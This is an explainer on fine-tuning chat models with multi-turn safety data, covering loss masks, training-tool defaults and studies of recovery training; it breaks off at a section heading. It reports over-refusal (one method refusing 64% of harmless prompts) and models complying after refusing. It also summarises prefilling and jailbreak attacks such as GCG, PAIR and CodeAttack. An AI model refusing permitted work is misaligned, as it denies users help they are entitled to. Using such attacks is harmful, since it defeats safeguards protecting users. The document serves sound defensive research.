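# Handling unsafe assistant turns in multi-turn safety fine-tuning data

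## How unsafe assistant turns enter training data and what the loss does with them

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model to a purpose by training it on examples of the text developers want. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make this text more probable. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for outside developers, describes the method as supplying correct responses to prompts. Companies that build chat models also use SFT for safety, by training on dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines.

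Multi-turn dialogues that developers collect for safety work often contain an unsafe assistant turn, meaning an assistant reply that gives harmful help or content, before the final turn. The dialogue may still end exactly as the developer wants, with the assistant refusing when the user presses for more. But the unsafe reply has the same "assistant" label as the refusal, and many common settings train the model to imitate both.

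### Where unsafe turns come from

Many unsafe turns are in the data because people deliberately elicited them. In red-teaming, people try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can find its weak points. Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, built an interface that invited participants to hold open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and "make the AI behave badly". After each message, the participant saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a preference model, a separate model that scores replies, here giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

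In an earlier project at Anthropic, the same kind of choice also shaped the dialogues themselves. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to chat with models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At every turn the worker chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. Workers collecting helpfulness data chose the more helpful reply, while those doing red-teaming chose the more harmful one. Red-teaming conversations therefore drifted towards harm, with each new request following the more harmful replies chosen so far. The main batch contained 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, at about four per conversation, or roughly ten thousand red-teaming dialogues.

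Crowdworkers had to continue from whichever of two replies they judged more harmful, even when both were refusals. Their judgements were also noisy, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with them on which reply was better only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who reuses such logs therefore has to check which of the chosen replies are unsafe.

Bai and colleagues trained a preference model on the pairs from these dialogues instead of running SFT on them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own reply to a stored prompt and receives the preference model's score as a reward. The harmful replies from earlier turns served only as context, but they still caused trouble. Early models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who voiced any displeasure. The researchers traced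 part of the problem to how they collected the data. Because workers always steered towards harm, the models never learned what a good reply looks like beyond the first turn of a hostile conversation. The data marked replies to avoid but included few worth imitating, such as one that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it.

As a partial remedy, the team trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This follows from the researchers' own interpretation of what went wrong. They also recommended that others let workers choose the better reply, but noted in a footnote that in early trials, workers who had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply sometimes got confused and made errors.

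Automated red-teaming replaces the human attacker with a program, often a second language model, that writes the user's messages and revises them when the target refuses. A log of a successful attack contains at least one harmful reply by definition. These logs are easy to produce in bulk, and the model later trained on them can be different from the one that gave the harmful replies.

Unsafe turns also come from logs of ordinary use. OpenAI's guide suggests historical and logged data as raw material for training examples. Nobody selected the replies in such logs for harm, but chat models sometimes comply with harmful requests, and the logs include those replies. Labels for each turn help a great deal. Bai and colleagues tested their preference model on Bot Adversarial Dialogues, a set of a few thousand conversations between people and an AI system in which every AI reply is labeled harmful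 or not harmful. A developer without such labels must first find the unsafe turns, and the training tool will treat any the developer misses like ordinary replies.

Finally, developers write conversations with bad assistant turns by hand. In *What does the "weight" parameter do when fine-tuning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user proposed a dialogue in which the assistant names Los Angeles as the capital of the United States, then apologises and answers Washington when questioned. The aim was to teach a bot to recover from its own mistakes. A safety team can build the same structure around a harmful reply. This gives the team full control over the content, but a reply written by a person may differ from anything the model would have produced. Bai and colleagues suspected a similar mismatch when their preference model, trained only on model-written replies, confidently misjudged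 a reply their staff had written.

### The weighted loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. SFT compares these predictions with the text in the example and computes a loss, a number that is large when the model found the text improbable. The loss has this form:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}), \qquad w_t \in \{0,1\}$$

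Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model's current parameters $\theta$, and $w_t$ is a weight. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the manual page for a popular open-source training tool, gives the same sum without explicit weights. The tool leaves positions out of the sum by giving them a special label. Thinking Machines Lab, the company behind the training service Tinker, includes the weights in its code, which computes the loss as minus the sum of each weight times the log-probability of its token.

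A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training changes $\theta$ to reduce the total loss, which it can do only by raising the probability of tokens with weight 1. Among these, the tokens the model found least likely offer the largest possible reductions.

A token with weight 0 adds nothing to the loss, however improbable it was. It remains in $y_{<t}$ for every later token, so the model still conditions on it, and gradients from the loss on later tokens still pass through the activations computed for it. An example's loss mask is the full list of its token weights, each 0 or 1. A target turn is an assistant reply whose tokens have weight 1.

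Two masks are common for dialogues. All-assistant loss puts weight 1 on every assistant reply and 0 on everything else. Last-turn loss puts weight 1 on the final assistant reply only. Goru, Mehta and Jain (2025), in *Efficient Single-Pass Training for Multi-Turn Reasoning*, write out the all-assistant loss for a dialogue of $N$ exchanges, with user messages $h_i$ and assistant messages $a_i$. In slightly simplified notation:

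$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(a_i \mid h_1, a_1, \ldots, h_{i-1}, a_{i-1}, h_i)$$

Last-turn loss keeps only the term for $i = N$, so earlier replies serve only as conversation history. In the full sum, each earlier reply is also the target in its own term, and it is part of the history in every later term.

Computing the loss on all assistant replies together takes less computation than training turn by turn. A dialogue with ten assistant replies yields ten targets from a single pass through the model, whereas turn-by-turn training needs ten passes over growing stretches of the same text. Goru and colleagues point out that both methods give the same total loss. All-assistant loss is therefore an efficient choice for ordinary chat data, with little downside as long as every reply is good.

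Models that reason before they answer complicate this. Their reasoning is available while they write a reply but is removed from the history afterwards, so a plain single pass would expose later turns to earlier reasoning that they won't have when the model is deployed. Goru and colleagues solve this by duplicating each visible reply. One copy follows the reasoning and counts in the loss, while the other serves as history at weight 0. By their analysis, computing time then grows with the square of the number of turns instead of the cube. The reasoning also has weight 1, so if an unsafe turn includes its reasoning, all-assistant loss trains the model on that reasoning as well as the harmful reply.

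### Why "assistant tokens only" still includes the unsafe turn

Newcomers to SFT are soon told to train on assistant tokens only. The alignment researcher Sam Marks gives this advice in *When doing supervised fine-tuning on chat data*, and calls training on whole transcripts by far the most common mistake he sees in empirical alignment research. He reasons that a developer normally wants the model to answer users, not write their messages. A friend of his made the mistake in 2021 with a customer-service model, which then made a highly inappropriate sexual comment during a demonstration to a potential customer. The friend eventually worked out that a user had once written the comment.

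The advice is sound for that problem, although a commenter on the post questioned how much the mistake matters outside research, and the reply conceded that odd effects in standard commercial settings would be mildly surprising. The rule sorts text by speaker, so an unsafe assistant turn keeps weight 1. The outcome in the customer-service example would have been no better if the comment had come from the assistant. In Marks's own example of a longer chat, the assistant refuses to tell a joke, the user replies with sarcasm, and the assistant refuses to recognise the sarcasm. Marks puts loss on both assistant replies, either in one training example or split over two, which is correct because he wants the model to learn both. If the first reply were a harmful answer instead, the same recipe would train the model to give it.

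### A worked example

The rest of this discussion uses the following dialogue. A user makes a harmful request, and the assistant complies with an unsafe reply of 200 tokens. The user then asks for more, and the assistant refuses in 40 tokens.

All-assistant loss trains the model on both replies, which total 240 tokens. If the trainer averages the loss over tokens, the harmful reply's 200 tokens get 83% of the weight. The refusal, which gave the developer a reason to keep the dialogue, gets the other 17%. Last-turn loss trains the model only on the refusal's 40 tokens.

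Under all-assistant loss, the example trains the model to comply with the bare request, and to refuse when the context also includes a harmful reply and a follow-up. Every new conversation opens in the first of those situations. Last-turn loss removes the training to comply, but the example then has no target for a reply to the bare request, so it doesn't train the model to refuse there either.

The way a trainer averages the loss also affects how much each reply counts. Suppose a developer splits the dialogue into two examples, as Marks allows, and the trainer averages within each example before combining them. The harmful reply then accounts for half of the loss weight instead of 83%. The equality that Goru and colleagues note between single-pass and turn-by-turn training holds for summed losses but not for this kind of averaging. A trainer that instead pools all target tokens in a batch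 gives long replies more weight than short ones, and in safety data the compliant replies will often be longer than the refusals.

Tokens can influence training more or less than their share of the total suggests. A model that already refuses most harmful requests will assign very low probability to the opening words of the unsafe reply, so those few tokens produce a large loss and a large gradient. After the opening, much of the reply may be easy to predict and add little. The 83% is best read as a measure of how much of the example trains the model toward unsafe replies.

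### What common tools do by default

Developers rarely write the mask themselves. They pick a training tool and get its default, and the defaults disagree.

TRL is Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models after their initial pretraining. In version 1.12, TRL computes the loss on the entire sequence for plain chat data, including user messages, because the setting `assistant_only_loss` is off by default. Marks warns against this practice. Turning the setting on produces all-assistant loss, provided that the chat template, which turns messages into a single text, marks where the assistant's words begin and end. TRL adds these marks itself for well-known model families. To get last-turn loss, a developer can store the history as a "prompt" and the final reply as a "completion", because TRL then computes the loss only on the completion. Developers can also supply text already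 split into tokens, with a column of labels in which −100 excludes a token from the loss. This lets them mask one unsafe turn in the middle of a dialogue and still train on the turns around it.

Length limits can cut the refusal out of a training example. By default, TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of a sequence, so a long red-teaming dialogue loses its end, where the refusal is. With all-assistant loss, the model may then train on the harmful reply without the refusal. OpenAI's service also removes tokens from the end of an overlong example, but its limit is 65,536 tokens for the models it lists, and few dialogues are that long.

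LLaMA Factory, another open-source tool, trains on every assistant reply by default. LLaMA Factory's *Arguments* lists two relevant switches, both off by default: `train_on_prompt`, which adds the user's side to the loss, and `mask_history`, which restricts training to the current turn and so gives last-turn loss. LLaMA Factory's *Data Preparation* states that the model also learns from the responses in the history, so a developer who assumes the history is only context will train on those responses unintentionally.

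According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, each assistant message can carry a `weight` of 0 or 1, and 0 turns off training on that message. In the examples there, a sarcastic chatbot called Marv gives a plain factual answer at weight 0, the user asks for more sarcasm, and Marv answers again, sarcastically, at weight 1. The content is harmless, but the structure is the same as in the worked example under last-turn loss, where the unwanted reply stays as context and the model learns the better one.

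When no message weights are set, OpenAI's fine-tuning service trains on all assistant messages, according to documentation that a developer quotes in the forum thread *How to assign weights during chat based fine tuning?*. In an older thread, *Fine-tuning with conversation format*, one participant guessed that only the last message counted, and another thought the model would be trained to produce every reply. A third settled the question by quoting OpenAI's cookbook, which described the final entry as the completion and the rest as the prompt. A developer who relied on that passage and then uploaded red-teaming dialogues under the later default would have trained on every unsafe turn in them.

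OpenAI is phasing out its option. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will lose the ability to create jobs on 6 January 2027, according to the notice quoted in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*. The format will remain in use after that, because Fireworks AI, which hosts and fine-tunes models, has adopted the same 0-or-1 weight for individual messages. Fireworks also accepts a weight for a whole example, such as 0.5 or 2.0, but this scales the good and bad turns of a dialogue by the same amount, so it cannot separate them.

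Tinker, by contrast, trains only on the last assistant message by default, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 201*. Other options include training on all assistant messages, training on all messages regardless of role, and a customised mode that reads a flag on each message. In the tutorial's example dialogue, which has two assistant replies, 32 of the 100 tokens count in the loss by default. Training on all assistant messages raises this to 47 by adding the 15 tokens of the earlier reply.

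The table applies each default to the worked example, leaving out formatting markers. The TRL result assumes that the two user messages total 60 tokens.

| Tool | Default targets for chat data | Share of target tokens from the unsafe reply | How to exclude the unsafe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | Every token, user messages included | 200 of 300 (67%) | Custom labels, or history stored as the prompt |
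| LLaMA Factory | Every assistant reply | 200 of 240 (83%) | `mask_history`, which excludes all earlier replies |
| OpenAI | Every assistant reply | 200 of 240 (83%) | `weight` of 0 on the message |
| Tinker | Last assistant reply | 0 of 40 (0%) | Already excluded; per-message flags for other cases |

TRL's 67% is lower than 83% only because the total includes user text. All 200 harmful tokens are still targets, and the user's harmful request is now a target too.

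Printing the weights, as Thinking Machines Lab does, is an easy precaution with any tool. In the forum thread *Unable to get "weight" field to work*, a developer describes adding deliberate mistakes to a dataset at weight 0 and finding that the tuned model seemed to have learned them anyway, as if the weight had been 1. The mask may have failed to apply, or the model may have picked up the mistakes from context, and a single report isn't enough to tell which. Printing the weights would at least show whether the mask was applied.

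### The available treatments

A developer who finds an unsafe turn can train on it like any other reply, keep it as context with a loss weight of 0, rewrite it as a safe reply, truncate the dialogue at a chosen turn, or delete the turn or the whole dialogue. The developer can also use the reply as a negative target, so that training lowers its probability, for example by making it the rejected reply in a preference pair. Developers who never look for unsafe turns will train on them if they use the default settings of TRL, LLaMA Factory or OpenAI.

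## Keeping the unsafe turn as context and masking its loss

A developer can set the loss weight of the unsafe turn to 0, which keeps the refusal that made the dialogue worth collecting without training the model to write the harmful reply before it. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025) mask the harmful text in their training data so that the model does not learn a habit of producing harmful content first and safe content afterwards.

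Models do pick up such habits. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, ran ordinary SFT on replies that opened with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer anyway. The tuned model did the same, declining to help with a cyberattack and then listing the steps. Computing loss on every assistant turn in the worked example would train the opposite sequence, a harmful answer followed by a refusal one turn later.

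Masking also leaves the dialogue unchanged. When a user asks for more detail on "the second step", the request only makes sense if the assistant's text describing that step is still there. The developer only has to set a flag and doesn't need to write new text.

The best argument for this treatment is that it covers a situation missing from other training data. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, point out that people writing SFT examples have no natural reason to include a refusal that follows harmful text. Reinforcement learning rarely supplies such examples either, because a model that already refuses almost never produces the harmful text itself. Red-teaming logs contain many examples of this situation, and masking lets a developer use them.

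### How masked text still affects training

A transformer, the design used in current chat models, computes a hidden state (a long list of numbers) for every token at every layer. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position use the hidden states at earlier positions. When the model predicts the first word of the refusal in the worked example, it uses the hidden states of the 200 tokens in the unsafe reply.

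Gradients from the loss on the refusal run back along the same path, into those hidden states and the computation that produced them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, make this explicit by supposing that the model has a separate copy of its parameters, $\theta_i$, at each position $i$. With loss weights added, their formula for the gradient becomes:

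$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} w_j \sum_{i \le j} \nabla_{\theta_i}\, \ell_j$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the loss on the token the model predicts at position $j$, and $w_j$ is that token's weight. For a position $i$ inside the unsafe reply, the mask removes the term with $j = i$, which would have trained the model to write the next harmful token, but keeps the terms where $j$ is in the refusal. With 200 masked tokens and 40 target tokens, 8,000 pairs $(i, j)$ connect the unsafe reply to the refusal.

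Yuan and colleagues write that harmful tokens receive no gradient in their method. This is true of the tokens as targets, since the loss has no term for predicting them, but the hidden states computed over those tokens still receive gradient from the loss on the refusal.

Wu and colleagues measured how much these cross-position terms matter by training models without them. They first used an artificial task in which good answers depended on preparation at earlier positions. In one setting, normal training reached an error of 0.003, while training without the terms reached 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. On ordinary text, small models on the scale of GPT-2 did nearly as well without the terms, although the gap grew with model size and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. All these models had a loss at every position, so each hidden state had to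 support the prediction at its own position first. A masked position has no loss of its own within the training example, so the later refusal could influence the hidden state there more than these experiments suggest.

A model may not need to learn many new internal representations to refuse after harmful text. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) inserted an assistant header, the short run of tokens that normally opens an assistant reply, at many points within harmful and harmless replies. A simple linear classifier trained on the hidden states at the header distinguished harmful from harmless replies with over 99.5% accuracy across several model families. The hidden states of safety-trained models thus already encode whether the preceding text is harmful. Training on a refusal after a masked turn may mostly teach the model to refuse when this existing signal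 is present.

A model uses the same parameters at every position, so an update that makes the refusal more likely also changes the model's predictions inside the unsafe reply. The loss does not control whether this makes the unsafe text more or less likely. Masking avoids directly training the model to produce harmful text, but only experiments can show whether the probability of that text changes.

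### From consistent personas to refusals after harmful text

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes the same mask as part of a fix for a different problem. The chat model tended to lose track of its system message, a standing instruction such as "Act as Oscar Wilde", as a conversation went on. The developers created training dialogues with the instruction attached to every user message, then removed it from all but the first. The model had written its earlier replies with the instruction repeated each time, so those replies no longer matched the edited dialogue. To keep this mismatch from hurting training, the team set the loss to 0 on all tokens from previous turns, including assistant messages. The resulting model kept strong attention on the system message for a larger part of the dialogue. The masked replies were harmless, so the result supports last-turn loss as a training method but doesn't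 show whether it works with unsafe histories.

Qi and colleagues masked the loss on harmful text within a single reply. They had found that safety training mostly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply. A safety-trained model may give almost no probability to the first word of a harmful answer, yet readily continue the answer once that word is in place. A prefilling attack exploits this by supplying a harmful prefix for the model to continue.

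As a remedy they built recovery examples from triplets of a harmful request $x$, a harmful reply $h$ and a refusal $r$. Training minimises:

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The harmful tokens $h_{\le k}$ appear only to the right of the bar, as context. In half the cases, $k$ is 0 and the example is a plain refusal. In the other half, $k$ is a random number from 1 to 100, and the refusal begins wherever the harmful text breaks off, often mid-sentence. The second term trains on harmless requests $x'$ with the model's original answers $y'$, to preserve its usefulness, and $\alpha$ is 0.2.

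The safety data had only 256 triplets. Most of the requests came from the red-teaming data of Ganguli and colleagues. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy with its safety training undone wrote the harmful replies. The researchers then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on this data for 10 passes.

Training cut the harmful compliance rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when the test supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it supplied 40. The model also improved against attacks that contain no harmful prefix. Against GCG, which searches for a string of text that makes the model comply, the rate on the AdvBench test set fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Against an attack that tries many sampling settings and keeps the worst output, it fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on the researchers' main test set. The model's win rate against an older OpenAI model, a measure of usefulness, fell only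 slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

These are large effects for so little data, and the test prefixes came from a different model than the training prefixes. But every test prefix was shorter than the longest training prefix, and the starting model had already had Meta's safety training. Half of the safety examples were plain refusals, so the before-and-after numbers do not separate the effect of the masked prefixes from that of the refusals.

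Yuan and colleagues provide that separation. Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training (DeRTa), has a loss with two terms for a harmful request $q$, a safe reply $r$ and a harmful reply $\hat r$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\log p_\theta(r \mid q, \hat r_{<k}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{|\hat r|} \log p_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid q, \hat r_{<t})$$

The first term is a recovery example with a masked prefix, as in Qi and colleagues' method, except that $k$ can be anything up to the full length of the harmful reply. The second term also computes a loss on the harmful reply, training the model at every position to produce the word "sorry" instead of the harmful token that came next. A 200-token harmful reply therefore trains the switch away from harmful content at 200 positions, while the first term trains it at one.

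The training data included 3,000 harmful requests from the BeaverTails dataset, with safe replies from GPT-3.5-turbo and harmful ones from a maliciously tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, plus 60,000 ordinary instruction examples. The models were LLaMA3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and two sizes of Mistral. Across six attacks, LLaMA3-70B's average harmful compliance rate was 70.6% with standard safety training and 8.8% with DeRTa. For the larger Mistral model, the rates were 79.1% and 8.7%. DeRTa also lowered the rate from 34.9% to 2.2% for LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety.

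The table gives the harmful compliance rate of LLaMA3-70B, in percent, with each part of the method alone.

| Attack | Standard safety training | Masked prefix only | "Sorry" term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack (request hidden in code to complete) | 86.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| PAIR (a second model rewrites the request) | 76.0 | 78.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
| JailbreakChat (ready-made jailbreak prompts) | 41.0 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
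| SelfCipher (request posed as a cipher) | 51.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CompletingAttack (chat formatting removed) | 95.0 | 25.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| AutoDAN (automated prompt search) | 74.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

The masked prefix alone helps most against CompletingAttack, where the model simply continues a text that is heading towards harm. It does nothing against CodeAttack or PAIR, which disguise the request. A developer who only masks unsafe turns can therefore expect results closer to the second column of numbers than to DeRTa's main results. The full method raised over-refusal on a test of harmless but alarming-sounding questions from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 such questions to the training data brought over-refusal back down to 18.0%, with average harmful compliance at 13.2%.

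### What researchers have built on the recipe

The main successor, *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), applies the recipe to reinforcement learning with models that reason before they answer. Its method, RECAP, inserts flawed reasoning from another model and has the trained model continue from there. The inserted text is masked as before, so only the tokens after it count in the objective. The inserted reasoning leans towards complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

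The training data contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests likely to be wrongly refused, and 3,000 maths problems. On a test with injected unsafe reasoning, an 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 45.1% of the time before training, 79.2% after reinforcement learning without inserted reasoning, and 98.7% after RECAP. On a set of jailbreak prompts without injected reasoning, it gave safe answers 88.8% of the time after RECAP and 72.9% after reinforcement learning without inserted reasoning.

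Peng and colleagues also found that safety peaked when about half of the harmful requests carried inserted unsafe reasoning. When all of them did, safety fell because the model no longer practised starting safely by itself. Longer insertions generally helped more between 100 and 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined. Inserting safe reasoning worked worse than inserting nothing, so the benefit seems to come from correcting a flawed start rather than from having extra text in the context.

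*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adopts this idea and adds flawed reasoning to half of its training data. It uses the same procedure to generate the flawed reasoning for training and testing, so its results are a weaker check on whether recovery extends to unfamiliar text. In mathematics, *Can Large Reasoning Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (2025) reports a smaller gain of the same kind. A model whose training included deliberately wrong working solved 24% of problems with a misleading start, compared with 19% for a model trained only on clean problems. Both models scored 41% on the standard test.

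The original method is less reliable on longer prefixes. Zhang and colleagues gave harmful 500-token prefixes to a version of Gemma 2 that had undergone Qi-style recovery training. It refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% for the same model without the training. The training still helped a great deal, but far less reliably than the results for 5 to 40 tokens would suggest. Unsafe turns in real logs are often hundreds of tokens long.

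### A harmful prefix and a completed unsafe turn

Almost all of this evidence concerns a harmful prefix inside one reply or one stretch of reasoning, where the model recovers by breaking off partway through the text. In a multi-turn dialogue, the unsafe reply is already complete, the user has written a new message, and the model begins a fresh reply after a new assistant header. To recover at that point, the model has to decline the next request even though the assistant granted the last one.

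The header probably makes the second task easier. Zhang and colleagues found that inserting an assistant header in the middle of a harmful reply often makes a model refuse, with no further training. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in fewer than 25% of cases after a 100-token harmful prefix. With the header inserted, it refused in over 95%, even after 500 tokens. After a completed turn, the next reply already starts with such a header, so the model may already do some of what prefix training teaches. If so, training on masked turns would bring a smaller gain than you would expect from the drop from 42.1% to 2.8%, because the model would start from a better baseline.

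Other differences work against the model. *SafeMT* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, suggests that detailed, cooperative replies earlier in a dialogue lead models to answer later harmful requests in the same way. This is one of several hypotheses it gives for why compliance rises in longer dialogues, and it has not isolated the effect. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) found that LLaMA2-7B's attention to its system message was nearly constant within a turn but markedly lower after each new one. Safety instructions in a system message may therefore influence the second reply less than they would the middle of the first, although the study shows only that attention and instruction-following decline together.

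Prefix training also has no new user message, only the original harmful request. After a completed turn, the user may ask for more of the same, change the subject, or ask something harmless about the earlier reply. Prefix examples don't train the model to tell these cases apart.

Yuan and colleagues expect DeRTa to extend naturally to multi-turn dialogue but say they have not verified this, because all their data was single-turn. The most encouraging evidence comes from *TRACE* (2026), which trains only on single requests, each paired with a safe and a harmful reply, and treats every partial reply as a history. It had the lowest harmful compliance rate in all 35 combinations of five models and seven multi-turn attacks, so training within one reply can improve safety across several turns. But TRACE also lowers the probability of parts of the harmful replies, so its results cannot be attributed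 to masked context alone.

### Masking the whole turn or only its unsafe spans

An unsafe turn is rarely harmful throughout. It may open with harmless background or close with a refusal. A turn-level mask excludes the whole turn from the loss, while a span-level mask excludes only the harmful parts, so the model still trains on the rest.

The method in *Shape it Up!*, called STAR-DSS, makes this distinction automatically. A guardrail model, which is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, reads the request and the reply so far. Its probability for "safe" becomes a score $s_t$ between 0 and 1, which it updates every five tokens in the main experiments. In simplified notation, the loss is:

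$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[\, s_t \big(-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big) + (1 - s_t)\,\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}_t \Big]$$

$\mathrm{KL}_t$ measures how far the model's predictions at token $t$ have moved from those of the original, safety-trained model. The loss is ordinary SFT when the score is near 1, but when it is near 0, the model does not learn the token and is held close to its original behaviour. A plain span mask would also prevent the model from learning the token, by setting its weight to 0, but would not keep the predictions from drifting.

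*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* reports results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on an entirely harmful dataset. Ordinary SFT lowered the share of safe replies on AdvBench from 90.2% to 3.3%. Dropping every example that the guardrail flagged kept the share at 79.2%, and STAR-DSS kept it at 89.4%. With training on HH-RLHF, a set of multi-turn dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and red-teaming work, 32.1% of replies were safe after ordinary SFT and 88.5% after STAR-DSS.

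Filters and spans differed most when replies mixed safe and unsafe text. The researchers appended two sentences to each harmful reply, claiming it was harmless. The guardrail then missed 34% of the harmful examples instead of 3%, and the share of safe replies after filtering fell to 14.8%. STAR-DSS still kept 84.6% of replies safe, because the score was already low before the misleading sentences began. When the harmful replies opened with a refusal instead, STAR-DSS kept 91.9% of replies safe, while a method from Qi and colleagues that mainly protects the first five tokens kept 1.0%. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), which restricts changes to the tokens that carry a model's refusals, also remains effective under refusal-like openings, with harmful compliance between 3.8% and 5.5% on three tests, compared with 57.5% to 96.5% for ordinary SFT.

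None of this shows that masking spans works better than masking whole turns, because the HH-RLHF comparison includes only ordinary SFT and STAR-DSS. The researchers varied $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 2 but did not try 0, so we can't tell how much of the protection comes from withholding the harmful tokens and how much comes from keeping the model close to its original behavior.

A span mask can also miss the start of an unsafe reply. A person marking unsafe spans by hand might leave words such as "Sure, here is an overview" at weight 1 because they look harmless, but after a harmful request they are the beginning of compliance. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the harmful compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the first few tokens changed most, so a mask error there does the most damage. STAR-DSS reduces this risk because its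 guardrail receives the request along with the reply, and on the fully harmful dataset its average score was near 0 from the start. A hand-made mask should begin at the first word of any reply that complies with a harmful request.

### The worked example with a mask

In the worked example, a turn-level mask gives the same targets as last-turn loss, namely the 40 tokens of the refusal. The end-of-turn marker after the unsafe reply should also get a loss weight of 0, since it is part of that reply.

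Suppose the first 50 tokens of the unsafe reply are general background and the other 150 are harmful. A span-level mask would add the 50 tokens to the targets, for a total of 90. More than half of the targets would then train the model to start answering a harmful request, and the model can learn the background text from any ordinary example. The turn-level mask is therefore better for this dialogue. A span-level mask makes more sense for a long, mostly useful reply with one harmful passage, such as a coding session in which the assistant adds a single dangerous function to a legitimate program. It also suits a reply that turns harmful and then corrects itself, because a turn-level mask would discard the correction, which is an example of recovery.

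The masked dialogue still has no training target directly after the original request. Qi and colleagues left the harmful text out of half their safety examples, and RECAP worked best with about the same proportion. A developer can do the same by pairing each masked dialogue with a second example that contains only the original request and a refusal.

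## Rewriting, truncating or deleting the unsafe turn

Masking the unsafe reply leaves the model no training target after the user's first harmful request. Rewriting replaces that reply with a refusal, so the model trains on the right answer at the point where the assistant went wrong.

The case for this is strong. In ordinary use, the earlier assistant turns in a conversation are the model's own replies, so a model that declines the first harmful request will seldom need to recover from having granted it. Recovery also comes late. In the worked example, the user already has 200 tokens of harmful help by the time the assistant refuses.

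Cleaning also removes the harmful reply from the data, so no default setting in the training tool can make it a training target. Masking leaves the reply in the context, so the developer depends on the tool to apply the loss weights correctly and on the model not to pick up the harmful text from context.

This protection covers only the data that the developer cleans. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) warn in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* that a model fine-tuned on clean data can still produce offensive language learned in pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage of training on general text. Cleaning also discards refusals that follow harmful text. Qi and colleagues found that such refusals were already scarce, and researchers disagree about whether models need them. The argument also does not establish that removing harmful tokens prevents imitation better than masking them,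 which requires a direct comparison.

### Four operations on the worked example

The simplest operation is to replace the unsafe reply with a refusal and truncate the dialogue there. If the unsafe reply was the first one, this leaves a single request and a single refusal. Otherwise, the good turns before it stay in place, so the example still trains the model to refuse in the middle of a conversation.

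A developer who wants to keep the conversation at its original length can replace the unsafe reply and regenerate everything after it. The second user message has to change because in it the user asks for more of something the assistant no longer provided, and the new message then needs a new answer.

Removing the exchange deletes both the first request and the unsafe reply. The user's follow-up becomes the opening message, and the original refusal answers it. Deleting only the assistant's reply would leave two user messages in a row, which many chat formats don't allow.

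The last option is to drop the whole dialogue.

The table assumes all-assistant loss and a replacement refusal of 40 tokens, the same length as the original one.

| Operation | Target tokens | What happens to the user's follow-up | What the developer loses or pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reply and stop | 40 | Deleted | The follow-up and the original refusal |
| Replace the reply and regenerate | 80 | Rewritten to fit the new refusal | The cost of writing and checking new turns |
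| Remove the exchange | 40 | Kept, without the text it refers to | The original request and the context for the refusal |
| Drop the dialogue | 0 | Deleted | The whole example |

Replacing and stopping leaves 40 target tokens, as masking did, but they now answer the bare request.

### When the next message refers to missing text

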